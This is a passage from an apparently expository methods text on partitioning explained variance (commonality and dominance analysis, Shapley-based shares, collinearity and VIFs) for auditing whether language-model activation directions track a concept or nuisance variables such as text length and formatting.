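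*Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* reports a regression in which an intelligence test, a visual threshold and gender explained 17% of the variance in emotion recognition scores. Of that explained variance, 23.32% was unique to the intelligence test, 14.26% was unique to the visual threshold, and the test and threshold shared another 14.26%. Every shared part that involved gender was negative. Because all seven parts must add up to 100%, gender's unique part must be more than 48% of the explained variance, which is more than gender explains on its own. Reading that unique part as the size of gender's relation to emotion recognition would overstate the relation.

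Suppression is less of a worry when the unique part is close to zero. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) compares a network with alternative models as predictors of brain activity, and warns that suppression probably inflates the unique variance of the alternatives. Since that variance was already very small, correcting for suppression would strengthen the conclusion that the alternatives add little. If an auditor finds a large unique part for the concept, the same correction could weaken the finding.

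### Partitioning on held-out texts

All the R² values so far come from exact correlations. With real data, the regression weights fit some of the noise in the texts used to estimate them, so a more demanding method estimates the weights on one set of texts and computes R² on another. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) defines this held-out R² as

R² = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of a model that always predicts the training mean

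where MSE is the mean squared error on the held-out data. A negative value means that the model predicted worse than the training mean. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* notes that this is often a sign of overfitting, though not always.

Unique parts can then be negative as well. An irrelevant predictor cannot lower R² on the texts used for fitting, but the small weight it gets by fitting noise makes predictions for new texts worse. If the concept adds nothing to the nuisance variables, R²(C, L, F) − R²(L, F) will on average be slightly below zero. An auditor should report a value such as −.004 unchanged and treat it as no evidence of a contribution. Setting negative values to zero before averaging over many layers or directions would push the average up.

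Regularization also gives this result. Ridge regression limits overfitting by using a penalty to shrink all the weights towards zero. *RABBiT* (2026) measures how much its model of brain responses to speech adds to a plain ridge model on held-out data. For signals averaged over brain regions, ridge alone had an R² of .0273 and RABBiT added .0210. For the residual signals, the two models combined scored slightly below RABBiT alone, so the unique part of the ridge model was slightly negative.

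The penalty also affects how much variance the model attributes to each block of predictors. Plain ridge regression applies one penalty to all predictors, and *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* points out that this can disadvantage small sets of features. In an audit, the concept is often a single column, while the nuisance variables could include hundreds of word counts. Banded ridge regression gives each block its own penalty. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* reuses the joint model's penalties in the smaller models, then corrects the R² estimates, because biased estimates can produce nonsensical portions of explained variance.

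Researchers use permutation tests to judge whether a small positive part of the explained variance could be due to chance. They shuffle the data many times in a way that destroys the relation in question, recompute the part each time, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* describes the version for a single R², which shuffles the model's predictions to show the R² a model would get if its predictions were unrelated to the data.

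Testing the variance explained only by the concept requires a more careful shuffle. The null hypothesis is that the concept explains nothing beyond length and formatting, so the shuffle must preserve their relation to the score. Shuffling the concept ratings across all texts does this, but it also destroys the correlation between the ratings and length. It is better to regress the ratings on the nuisance variables, shuffle only the residuals, and add them back to the predicted ratings.

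### Predicting activations from features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used unique variance to compare what different features contribute to a model's activations. Their encoding probe uses ridge regression to predict activations from several sets of features at once, whereas a probe usually predicts features from activations. They measured each set's unique variance by removing that set, refitting the regression, and recording how much the unexplained variance rose on a test split.

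They applied it to BERT, a text model, and to three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the pretrained model, one tuned to transcribe speech and one tuned to identify speakers. The features covered acoustics, phonetics, speaker identity, syntax and word meaning. The data came from 100 hours of recorded audiobooks, which gave about 230,000 pairs of features and activations for the speech models and 180,000 for BERT. They used a fifth of the data for testing.

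The results differed sharply from those of ordinary probes. In the pretrained speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing speaker identity from the encoding probe reduced the explained variance less than removing phonetics or acoustics did. In the top layers of the version tuned to identify speakers, removing speaker identity left almost all the variance unexplained. Removing phonetics made hardly any difference, although an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers. In the text model and the two speech models tested for this, syntax and word meaning each explained some unique variance, and word meaning explained more.

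Removing a feature set also makes the regression smaller, which could by itself raise the error. Shen and colleagues checked this by shuffling the set across samples instead of deleting it, and the results were nearly the same. They also compressed the 100 numbers that represented each word to 25, to match the number of acoustic features, and the unique variance of word meaning fell to about 57% of its original value. With 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. Word meaning's lead over syntax could therefore come partly from its larger number of columns, so Shen and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of the same feature set across models. An audit that compares one concept rating with a long list of nuisance variables has the same problem.

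Shen and colleagues state that the regression on all the features has the lowest unexplained variance by design. This is very likely with so much data, but it is not guaranteed on a test split. Their measure also covers the activations as a whole, and a feature can explain a tiny fraction of the total variance but most of the variance along one direction, as the readable speech sounds in the top layers suggest. To learn what drives a direction score, the auditor has to partition the variance of the score itself.

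### Shared variance between a language model and a brain

Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, asked why the activations of language models predict brain activity. They recorded seven people listening to stories in a brain scanner and predicted the responses from two sets of features. One set came from layer 15 of LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight language model. The other, SCRIBE, rates each content word on 65 interpretable properties, such as whether it concerns colour, motion or fear. For each small region of the brain scan, they fitted three ridge regressions on nine stories, using LLaMA2-7B alone, SCRIBE alone, and both. They then squared the correlation between each regression's predictions and the actual responses to a tenth story.

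| Part (whole brain) | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone, squared correlation | .039 |
| SCRIBE alone, squared correlation | .028 |
| Shared | .028 |
| Unique to LLaMA2-7B | .011 |
| Unique to SCRIBE | .0007 |

The shared part is 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explains and 98% of what SCRIBE explains. So a fairly simple description of word meaning accounts for most of what the language model predicts about the brain. Both percentages are shares of the explained variance, which is only about 4% of the total.

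Unlike held-out R², squared correlations are unaffected by errors of scale and cannot be negative, so even a prediction that runs in the wrong direction can get a positive score. Differences between squared correlations can still be negative. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* uses the same subtractions for speaking and listening, but reports square roots so that the parts are on the scale of correlations. These roots do not sum to the root of the total. In the constructed example, the concept-only, nuisance-only and shared parts would become .375, .305 and .468, which sum to 1.149, while the root of the total is .673.

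Kolling and Toneva tested each part with 1,000 permutations that broke the match between predictions and responses but kept blocks of neighbouring time points together. The unique part of SCRIBE exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled values in every region. However, the shuffle simulates a case where neither set of features predicts anything, so its values may vary too little to test whether SCRIBE adds anything to LLaMA2-7B. Stronger evidence is that SCRIBE's unique part was positive in all seven participants, which would happen once in 128 times if each participant were equally likely to fall on either side of zero. But they all heard the same test story, so the result might not hold for other stories.

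Removing any single property from SCRIBE reduced the shared part by at most about 3%, because the properties overlap. Removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27%, while the reductions from removing them one at a time added up to only 17%. The difference is variance that more than one of the properties could explain, like the .070 that length and formatting share in the constructed example.

The shared part is harder to interpret. Two of the four language models that produced the SCRIBE ratings belong to the same family as LLaMA2-7B, and Kolling and Toneva acknowledge that this could explain some of the overlap, although the ratings also agree well with human judgments. Speaking rate may also contribute to the overlap. SCRIBE sums its ratings over the words in each scan, so all 65 properties tend to rise when the speaker talks faster, and the LLaMA2-7B features may carry the same information.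 If brain activity follows speaking rate, part of the .028 is unrelated to meaning. Adding speaking rate as a third block would show how much.

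## Dominance analysis

Commonality analysis leaves .219 of the variance in the constructed example unassigned. An auditor who wants to rank the predictors or give each a single share needs another method. Dominance analysis compares two predictors by how much each raises R² when added to each model that contains neither. Budescu introduced it in *Dominance Analysis* (1993), and Azen and Budescu refined it in 2003.

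### Complete, conditional and general dominance

The seven R² values from the constructed example are enough to compute every gain used in dominance analysis. Each entry below is the R² after adding the predictor to the model minus the R² before.

| Already in the model | C adds | L adds | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .360 | .3025 | .250 |
| C | | .083 | .080 |
| L | .141 | | .010 |
| F | .190 | .0625 | |
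| C + L | | | .010 |
| C + F | | .013 | |
| L + F | .141 | | |

A predictor completely dominates another if it adds more R² to every model that contains neither of them. For the concept and length, there are two such models, the empty one and the one with formatting alone. The concept adds .360 to the empty model, against .3025 for length, and .190 to the model with formatting, against .0625. The concept also completely dominates formatting, adding .360 to the empty model, against .250, and .141 to the model with length alone, against .010.

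Length also completely dominates formatting, but narrowly. It explains more of the variance in the score by itself (.3025 against .250), but in a model that already contains the concept, it adds only .003 more than formatting does (.0833 against .0805). If formatting correlated .505 with the score instead of .500, it would add slightly more than length to that model, and neither nuisance would completely dominate the other.

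The two weaker kinds of dominance are based on average gains. A predictor conditionally dominates another if its average gain is larger at every model size. It generally dominates the other if the mean of those averages across model sizes is larger.

| Predictors already in the model | C | L | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .360 | .3025 | .250 |
| 1 | .166 | .073 | .045 |
| 2 | .141 | .013 | .010 |
| Average (general dominance) | .222 | .129 | .102 |

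For the concept, .166 is the average of .141 and .190, and .222 is the average of .360, .166 and .141. The three general dominance values sum to .453, the R² of the full regression.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but the converses can fail, according to the documentation of the R function *dominance*. If formatting correlated .505 with the score, length would still generally dominate it, with a weight of .128 against .105. With three predictors, complete and conditional dominance always agree. With four or more, the order can reverse in a single model without reversing in the average.

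A general dominance ranking can hide the fact that a predictor adds almost nothing once the others are in the model. RDocumentation's *Tools to Support Relative Importance Analysis* demonstrates the R package domir on a dataset of 32 cars, using a regression that predicts fuel economy from number of cylinders, engine shape and transmission type. Engine shape has a higher general dominance value than transmission (.203 to .177), but it adds only .003 when the other two predictors are already in the model, while transmission adds .034.

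Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, advises against the most detailed form of dominance analysis because the pattern of complete dominance becomes confusing with many predictors. She would rather put the effort into a better model of the causes. An audit with three or four entries doesn't have this problem, and its full table of gains takes up only a few lines.

Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, showed that the comparisons come out the same with adjusted R² or another criterion based on the error sum of squares. For complete dominance, this is because the two models in each comparison have the same number of predictors, so a penalty for model size affects both equally. The penalties differ when one entry is a single concept rating and the other is a block of several hundred word counts.

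### General dominance as a Shapley value

Write M for a model that leaves out predictor j, and p for the number of predictors. General dominance is then

GD(j) = (1/p) × Σ over k from 0 to p − 1 of [ average of R²(M + j) − R²(M) over all models M with k predictors ]

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, write it out for three predictors. For the concept, it becomes

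GD(C) = ⅓ × [ .360 + ½ (.141 + .190) + .141 ] = .222

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had already proposed a method in 1980 that gives the same number. They entered the predictors in every possible order, recorded how much each one added to R², and averaged each predictor's gains. Three predictors can be entered in six orders. The concept comes first in two of them, adding .360, and last in two, adding .141. In the other two it comes second, adding .141 after length and .190 after formatting. The average of the six gains is .222.

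The two methods give the same result for any number of predictors. A given set of k predictors makes up all the predictors before j in k!(p − k − 1)! of the p! orders. Its weight in the average over orders is therefore k!(p − k − 1)!/p!. This equals 1/p divided by the number of size-k sets that exclude j, which is the weight in the formula above. Statisticians often call the measure LMG after its three inventors.

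General dominance is also a Shapley value. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds to every possible smaller team. Here the predictors are the players, and the R² of a set of predictors is what that set would win alone. Grömping lists several researchers who reinvented the measure under different names, including Lipovetsky and Conklin, who derived it from the Shapley value in 2001.

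The shares sum to the R² of the full regression, because the gains sum to it in every order and each share is an average of gains. They are never negative on the data used to fit the regressions, though a useless predictor can get a slightly negative share on held-out texts.

### How grouping changes the verdict

An audit usually needs to compare the concept with all the nuisance variables together. Adding the general dominance of length and formatting gives .231, slightly more than the .222 for the concept. But the auditor could also enter and remove the two nuisances as one block. That leaves two entries and two orders:

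concept = ½ (.360 + .141) = .250

length and formatting = ½ (.3125 + .093) = .203

The concept now comes out ahead because treating length and formatting as a block excludes the two orders in which the concept enters between them. It gains only .141 and .190 in those orders. The scores, the texts and the full regression are the same.

The concept's share shrinks as the auditor adds columns for the nuisances. In a regression on the concept and log length alone, the concept gets .250 and length gets .193. If the auditor adds two more measures of length, such as log word and character counts, and they are practically copies of the first, R² stays at .443, but the concept's share falls to .196 and the three length measures together get .248. With nine such measures, the concept would get .163 and length .281. An auditor could therefore make a direction look more dominated by nuisances just by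 measuring the same nuisance repeatedly.

Entering all the length measures as one block restores the .250, because a block's R² depends on the information in its columns, not their number. The auditor can still divide the block's share among its members by averaging each member's contribution to R² over only the orders that keep the members next to each other. Game theorists call each member's average its Owen value. In the constructed example, four of the six orders keep the members together, and averaging over these splits the .203 into .115 for length and .088 for formatting.

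In domir, the "sets" option treats several variables as one entry, and the "all" option keeps a variable in every model. CRAN's *Package {domir}* explains that variables in "all" serve as covariates, so the general dominance values no longer sum to the overall fit. In the constructed example, keeping length in every model leaves .141 for the concept and .010 for formatting. The remaining .3025 goes to length before the comparison starts, which amounts to entering length first and makes the same causal assumption.

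Entering each nuisance separately suits an auditor deciding which one to remove from the prompts first. Grouping nuisances into blocks is better for comparing the concept with nuisances in general. The choice can reverse the result, so it is best to fix the blocks before seeing any shares.

### Credit for a predictor with no effect

Suppose that a direction responds only to length. The score correlates .60 with length, and formatting correlates .80 with length, so formatting correlates .48 with the score without affecting it. Length explains .36 of the variance by itself, formatting explains .2304 by itself, and together they still explain .36. The shares are

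formatting = ½ (.2304 + 0) = .115

length = ½ (.36 + .1296) = .245

Dominance analysis assigns formatting 32% of the explained variance, even though formatting has a weight of zero in the regression on both variables. Grömping's formula for two predictors gives the same share, since half of .36 × .80² is .115, or 32% of .36. As the correlation between the two predictors approaches 1, their shares become equal.

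The concept can also get a positive general dominance value when the direction does not respond to it. If formatting is replaced with an honesty rating that correlates .80 with length, the rating gets .115 although the direction does not respond to honesty. A positive value is therefore no evidence that the direction tracks the concept. An auditor who wants to know whether the concept adds anything should use the unique variance and the partial correlation, which would both be zero here.

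The car data contain a similar case. When decision trees replace linear regressions, transmission type explains .360 of the variance in fuel economy by itself and adds exactly zero to any model that already contains another predictor. Its general dominance is still .120 (a third of .360), or 16% of the variance the full tree explains.

Shapley's rules do give nothing to a player who adds nothing to any team. Formatting escapes that rule because it adds .2304 to the empty model. Feldman, an economist, wanted a stricter requirement known as exclusion, under which a predictor whose weight is zero in the full regression gets a share of zero. He designed a measure to satisfy it, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). PMVD also averages the gains over all orders, but it gives more weight to orders in which the strong predictors come early. The weight of an order is proportional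 to

1 / (product of the R² still missing after each step except the last)

An order that quickly reaches nearly the full R² has small numbers in the denominator, so it gets a large weight. In the constructed example, the two orders that begin with the concept get 63% of the total weight, compared with a third in dominance analysis.

Whether exclusion is a sensible requirement depends on the causal structure, as Grömping's two diagrams illustrate. The regression cannot show whether a predictor with a zero weight still affects the score through the other predictors, so she considers it a sensible precaution to even out shares between correlated predictors when the causal structure is unknown. For prediction, she accepts that a variable with a zero weight contributes nothing useful.

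In Grömping's simulations with four predictors, PMVD's shares were also distinctly more variable than those of general dominance when the predictors were positively correlated, as length and formatting usually are. PMVD's shares were less variable in some other settings, but by smaller margins. Grömping later described general dominance as closer to the raw correlations and PMVD as closer to the adjusted weights, and she thinks neither has a convincing theoretical basis.

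An older proposal multiplies each standardized weight by the predictor's raw correlation with the score. Pratt defended this measure with a set of axioms. It satisfies exclusion, and the total for a group of variables does not depend on whether the auditor enters them separately. However, a predictor's share can be negative. In the earlier example where a correlation of .10 reversed after adjustment for length, the concept's weight is −.3125 and its Pratt share is −.031. General dominance gives the concept .036 in the same data, which does not show that the adjusted relation is negative. Grömping rejects Pratt's measure because of its negative shares. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018) replied that her criticism has several flaws.

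The choice of measure matters even in the constructed example, where no correlation is extreme:

| Measure | C | L | F | L and F together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dominance, three entries | .222 | .129 | .102 | .231 |
| General dominance, two blocks | .250 | | | .203 |
| PMVD | .285 | .106 | .062 | .169 |
| Pratt | .260 | .110 | .083 | .193 |
| Relative weights | .229 | .122 | .102 | .224 |

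Every measure ranks the concept above length and length above formatting. The concept also outweighs the two nuisances combined in every row except ordinary general dominance with three entries. An auditor who used that row to call the direction "mostly nuisance" would be reporting a consequence of the method. The order of the individual predictors is a safer finding.

### Many predictors and approximate weights

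Dominance analysis needs the R² of every possible model, which means 2ᵖ − 1 regressions for p predictors, or over a million for twenty. For linear regression, the software can compute each R² quickly from the correlation matrix without going back to the texts, but thirty predictors would still require about a billion regressions. Grouping predictors into blocks greatly reduces the number. An audit with a concept rating, length, formatting and 725 word counts has 728 columns, but treating the word counts as one block leaves four entries, which need only 15 regressions.

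Relative weights, which Johnson proposed in 2000, do not require fitting models to subsets of the predictors. The method replaces the predictors with the closest possible set of uncorrelated variables and credits each new variable with its squared correlation with the score. It then divides this credit among the original predictors in proportion to their squared correlations with the new variable. The result equals general dominance when there are two predictors and is usually close when there are more. No share in the table differs by more than .007, though the differences were enough to put the concept ahead of the nuisances.

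Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the theory behind relative weights is flawed and that researchers should stop using them. Chang and Chen answer that the method needs no theory of its own if it is treated as an approximation to general dominance, and they compare the two in simulations. This is a fair defence when general dominance can't be computed exactly, but it can be in an audit with only a few blocks.

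### Software and reproducibility

Several R packages do the calculations, and domir and relaimpo give identical values on the car data. The relaimpo package offers general dominance under the name "lmg". PMVD is under a US patent, so it is included only in the version of relaimpo for users outside the United States. The *dominanceanalysis* package (Bustos Navarrete and Coutinho Soares, 2025) covers generalized linear models and models for grouped data as well as ordinary regression. The domir package works with any model that produces a measure of fit.

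The packages print a ranking whether or not the data support it, so the auditor also needs to know how easily the ranking could change. Azen and Budescu's method uses the bootstrap, which draws texts at random, with replacement, from the original sample to make a new sample of the same size. The auditor repeats the dominance analysis on perhaps a thousand such samples. For each pair of predictors, a sample scores 1 if the first dominates, 0 if the second does, and ½ if neither does. RDocumentation's *bootDominanceAnalysis* page describes the average of these scores as the degree to which the bootstrap samples reproduce the original pattern. The auditor can calculate this average separately for complete, conditional and general dominance.

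If 200 texts had exactly the correlations in the constructed example, length would completely dominate formatting in only about half of the bootstrap samples, because the margin is so small (.003). Small samples make many rankings this uncertain, including some with larger margins.

The averages do not work well as significance tests. Azen compared four ways of building confidence intervals for dominance and found that the one based on the probability that one predictor dominates another detected dominance too readily. Intervals for the shares can also be too narrow. In some of Grömping's simulations, bootstrap intervals for general dominance missed the true value up to about twice as often as they should have.

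### Uses on texts and neural networks

There seems to be no published dominance analysis of language-model activations. The closest work applies the method to text features or uses the same quantity on other kinds of networks.

*A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text as a Complement to Wearable* (2026) used dominance analysis to compare eight predictors of students' health. Seven were measures of language in the students' short texts, such as academic or forceful wording, and the eighth was the week of the semester. For one outcome, academic language received 36.2% of the explained variance, but its general dominance value was only .001392, so all eight predictors together explained about 0.4% of the variance in that outcome. Reports on direction scores should give the shares on the scale of R², or at least state the total R² next to the percentages.

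In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested general dominance, which they call Shapley R², on image classifiers. They generated synthetic images from a known causal graph, trained 90 networks on them, and used interventions to measure each concept's true contribution to a layer's variance. They then compared how well general dominance and seven other methods, including their own method ICON, estimated those contributions. ICON first combines the concepts into uncorrelated components, then assigns any shared variance to the concept that contributes most.

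ICON's average errors in two internal layers were .34 and .22, on a scale from 0 (perfect match with the truth) to 1 (complete disagreement). The best scores among the seven other methods were .52 and .39, and neither came from Shapley R². For each of the seven, between 65% and 79% of the error in these layers came from confounders and from concepts merely correlated with something the network used. Dominance analysis is likely to make errors of this kind, since it assigns .115 to formatting when only length matters.

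Direction scores may be easier to audit than whole layers. At the network's final output, which is a single number, partial R² had an error of .14 and ICON .15. Rane and colleagues explain that ordinary regression works well with a one-dimensional target. A direction score is also one number per text, so an audit of scores has less reason to use a special method. But their networks processed synthetic images, and the known truth came from a simulation they designed, so the result may not carry over to language models.

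Auditors with several direction scores for the same texts can run a dominance analysis on each score separately or on all of them jointly. Azen and Budescu (2006), in *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models*, extended the method to several outcomes at once and showed that a predictor may dominate another for every outcome separately but not for the outcomes together, or the other way round. They recommend the joint version when the correlations among the outcomes matter. Those correlations probably matter for eight emotion directions computed from the same activations, as in the study by Khan and colleagues.

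## Collinearity among nuisance variables

Length and formatting correlate .80 in the constructed example. Such strong linear dependence among predictors, called collinearity, makes the estimates of their separate weights imprecise. Collinearity between two nuisance variables does little harm to an audit, but collinearity between the concept and a nuisance variable can leave the auditor with almost no evidence about the concept.

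### The sampling variance of a weight

Regression weights vary from sample to sample. To find out by how much, start from the fact that the weight on the concept is the slope from regressing the score on e_C, the part of C that the other predictors do not explain:

b_C = Σ e_C S / Σ e_C²

Suppose that S is a linear function of the predictors plus independent noise ε with variance σ². The other predictors drop out of the numerator because e_C is uncorrelated with them, which leaves

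b_C = β_C + Σ e_C ε / Σ e_C²

where β_C is the true weight. The variance of b_C is therefore σ² / Σ e_C². If R_C² is the R² from regressing C on the other predictors, then Σ e_C² equals (1 − R_C²) Σ(C − C̄)², and so

variance of b_C = σ² / Σ(C − C̄)² × 1 / (1 − R_C²)

The first factor is the variance the weight would have if C were uncorrelated with the other predictors. The second factor is the variance inflation factor (VIF). Its reciprocal, 1 − R_C², is the tolerance, the share of C's variance that the other predictors don't explain. O'Brien (2007) derives the same formula with matrices in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*.

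With standardized variables, n texts and k predictors, the estimated variance of a weight is (1 − R²) × VIF / (n − k − 1). If 100 texts had exactly the correlations in the constructed example, the full regression would give:

| Predictor | R² on the other two | Tolerance | VIF | Weight | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | .250 | .750 | 1.33 | .433 | .087 | 4.97 |
| L | .679 | .321 | 3.11 | .200 | .133 | 1.50 |
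| F | .640 | .360 | 2.78 | .167 | .126 | 1.33 |

A coefficient's standard error grows with the square root of its VIF. For length, the standard error is √3.11 ≈ 1.76 times as large as it would be if length were uncorrelated with the other predictors.

### Condition indices

A VIF measures how much a predictor overlaps with all the others but doesn't identify which ones. Condition indices help locate the overlap. They are computed from the eigenvalues of the predictors' correlation matrix, which are the variances of the data along a set of uncorrelated directions. A very small eigenvalue means some weighted combination of the predictors hardly varies. The condition index of eigenvalue λᵢ is √(λ_max / λᵢ), and the largest index is the condition number. *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (2026), a systematic review, found that most studies report only the largest index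 and use "condition index" and "condition number" interchangeably.

The example has eigenvalues of 2.152, .657 and .191, so the condition indices are 1, 1.81 and 3.36. Regression software can also split the variance of each weight among the three eigenvectors. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is roughly length minus formatting. It accounts for 91% of the variance of length's weight and 83% of formatting's, but only 6% of the concept's.

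Manuals cite different warning levels for the condition number from the same 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. According to SAS's *The REG Procedure*, weak dependencies may start to affect the estimates at around 10, while R Documentation's *colldiag* counts 30 as large. The condition number also depends on whether the software subtracts each variable's mean first. If log length has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of .5, a regression on log length alone has a condition number of 20 without centring, because the column of log lengths is almost proportional to the intercept's column of ones. This near-proportionality does not affect the precision of log length's weight.

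### Testing the nuisances as a block

Neither length nor formatting reaches the t value of about 1.98 that a 5% test requires with 100 texts. But a t test, like a unique variance, reflects only what each nuisance adds to a regression that already contains the other, so these results don't show that neither matters.

The F test for the whole block avoids this error, and gives F = 8.2 for these 100 texts (p ≈ .0005). The errors of the two estimates have a correlation of −.76, so a sample that overstates the weight on length tends to understate the weight on formatting. The sum of the two weights is therefore estimated more precisely than either weight alone, at .367 with a standard error of .091.

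A variable with several categories, such as prompt format, also needs a block test. The regression represents it by 0/1 indicators for every category except a reference category. Allison (2012), in *When Can You Safely Ignore Multicollinearity?*, points out that if three categories hold 45%, 45% and 10% of the cases and the smallest is the reference, both indicators have VIFs of at least 3, even if the variable is unrelated to every other predictor. The block test, which tests the indicators together, gives the same result whichever category is the reference.

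Block tests lose power when the block includes many irrelevant columns. If the auditor added 20 irrelevant text statistics to length and formatting, F would typically fall from 8.2 to about 1.65, just below the 5% threshold of about 1.7.

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) studied why language models perform worse in some languages, testing seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. After allowing for model and benchmark, languages typically differed by about 8 percentage points of accuracy on understanding tasks and 9 on reasoning tasks. The researchers then considered a block of linguistic features: script, language family, the amount of online resources, and distance from English in syntax, sound and geography. Together, these features reduced the variance between languages by 79% on understanding (90% interval 57% to 93%) and 92% on reasoning (73%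 to 99%). Yet the individual intervals for all three distances included zero, as did the interval for tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens a model needs per word. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute this to collinearity with script and family.

That explanation is plausible, but there are others. The intervals come from a larger model than the 79% and 92% do, with extra predictors and interactions, so the single features and the block were tested alongside different predictors. If only one of the languages uses a given script, the term for that script can also absorb everything distinctive about that language, so the block partly encodes language identity. The effect of fertility on reasoning differed between models by about 6 points in either direction and nearly averaged out, so a block test on average weights would miss it.

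### Overlap between the concept and the nuisances

The concept's VIF is 1.33 whether or not the regression includes formatting. Formatting is unrelated to the concept at a fixed length, so it removes none of the variation in C that the estimate depends on. A new nuisance variable raises the concept's VIF only to the extent that it helps predict the concept. Adding a second measure of length that correlated .99 with the first would push the VIFs of both measures above 50 but would hardly change the concept's VIF.

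Allison gives an example from a study of whether graduation rates differ between public and private US colleges. Two of the control variables were average scores on the SAT and ACT admission tests. They correlated above .9, which gave each a VIF of at least 5.26, but the VIF of the public/private indicator was 1.04. He saw no need to drop either control.

Unlike overlap among nuisance variables, overlap with the concept itself makes the concept's weight harder to estimate. If the concept correlates .95 with length, its VIF is 1 / (1 − .9025) = 10.3, and less than a tenth of its variance is independent of length. The auditor would then need about 740 texts to estimate the concept's weight as precisely as 100 texts do in the constructed example, assuming the regression explains the same share of the score's variance.

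A yes/no label can be completely confounded with length even when its VIF is moderate. Suppose the log lengths of the dishonest prompts are spread evenly from 2 to 3, and those of the honest prompts from 3 to 4. Every honest prompt is longer than every dishonest one, but the label's VIF is only 4. The regression still produces a weight for honesty, which is supposed to be the difference in score between honest and dishonest prompts of the same length. No such prompts exist, so the estimate depends on extending a straight line from each class into a range where only the other class has data. If the score rises steeply with length around 3, where the classes meet, the honesty weight will include that rise, and the error cannot be detected from these texts. An auditor should therefore check how far the lengths of the two classes overlap, as well as the VIF.

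### Cut-offs

Allison starts to worry when a VIF exceeds 2.5. Others use 4 or 10, and some use 30. O'Brien objects to all fixed cut-offs because the VIF is only one of the factors that determine the precision of a weight. He compares three hypothetical regressions in which the predictor has the same weight and the same spread:

| VIF | R² of the regression | Cases | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | .40 | 100 | 3.00 |
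| 20 | .90 | 397 | 3.67 |
| 40 | .95 | 1,585 | 7.35 |

The weight with a VIF of 40 is the most precise of the three, partly because the regression leaves so little variance unexplained. Regressions in audits of direction scores are unlikely to fit this well. The full regression in the constructed example has an R² of .453, so a larger sample would have to make up for nearly all of the collinearity.

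O'Brien also argues that a significant weight is significant despite collinearity, because the standard error already includes the effect of the VIF. Collinearity is a concern for a null result when the interval is too wide to be useful, since the test may have had little chance of finding a real effect. In an audit, a high VIF is therefore a reason to distrust the finding that a concept "adds nothing" beyond length.

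This defence of significant results assumes that the regression includes every relevant variable. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, show that when one is missing, collinearity among the included predictors can magnify the resulting bias and push their weights in opposite directions. For example, suppose a direction responds only to sentiment, which correlates .50 with the score, .30 with the honesty rating and .10 with length. Honesty then correlates only .15 with the score. But if honesty and length correlate .90, a regression on honesty and length alone gives honesty a weight of .55 and length a weight of −.45. If they correlated .50, honesty's weight would be .17.

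Honesty's VIF in the misleading regression is 5.3, below the usual cut-off of 10. Adding sentiment would correct both weights to zero but raise the VIF to 6.9, so omitting sentiment made the VIF look better. Kalnins and Praitis Hill recommend checking that correlated predictors have the expected signs, and the negative weight on length would be a warning here. Their 2024 follow-up, *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors*, confirms that VIFs far above the usual cut-offs may be harmless, but only if the regression is perfectly specified. Auditors can seldom be sure of that, so a low VIF is not evidence that a weight is right.

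### Combining, dropping and shrinking

When the nuisances overlap only with each other, keeping them all and testing and reporting them as a block is usually enough. Combining them into an index sometimes works too. Replacing length and formatting with the average of their standardized values changes the concept's weight from .433 to .435 and leaves R² practically unchanged. This works because length and formatting have similar weights in the full regression. If length raised the score and formatting lowered it, the average would hide both effects.

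Dropping a variable is riskier. Length has the highest VIF, so an auditor following a cut-off would drop it first. Formatting can only partly substitute for length as a control, so the concept's weight would rise from .433 to .476. Dropping formatting instead would leave the weight at .433. O'Brien warns that removing a control changes what the remaining weights mean, and he would drop or combine variables only for a substantive reason, such as when two variables measure the same thing, as token and character counts do. Including both to test whether length matters amounts to controlling length for itself, which he calls the "partialling fallacy", after a 1968 paper by Gordon.

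Ridge regression makes the weights more stable, but it under-adjusts for the nuisances. It minimizes the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example, the direction responds only to length, and the honesty rating correlates .80 with length. Ordinary regression gives honesty a weight of zero. Ridge regression with λ = .1 reduces length's weight from .600 to .484, and honesty picks up part of the lost effect, with a weight of .084. Penalizing only length raises honesty's weight further, to .104. An auditor with more word-count variables than texts needs some kind of penalty, but should not treat a small positive weight on the concept as evidence that the direction tracks it.

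### Collecting different texts

Adding texts of the same kind also improves precision, unless the collinearity is perfect. O'Brien quotes the econometrician Arthur Goldberger, who noticed that textbooks devote many pages to multicollinearity and few to small samples. Goldberger suggested this was because small samples lacked an impressive name, and he proposed "micronumerosity".

Texts that break the correlation, such as short honest prompts and long dishonest ones, help much more than additional texts with the same correlation. Suppose an auditor has 100 texts in which the concept and length correlate at .95. Another 100 texts like them would halve the variance of the concept's weight. If the new texts had the same averages and spreads but no correlation between concept and length, the correlation in the combined set would be .475 and the VIF 1.29. The variance would fall by a factor of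 about 16.

### Matching on length

Auditors can also remove the correlation between length and class by choosing texts of similar length or by cutting or padding them. But length is collinear with other properties of a text, and cutting or padding may change these too.

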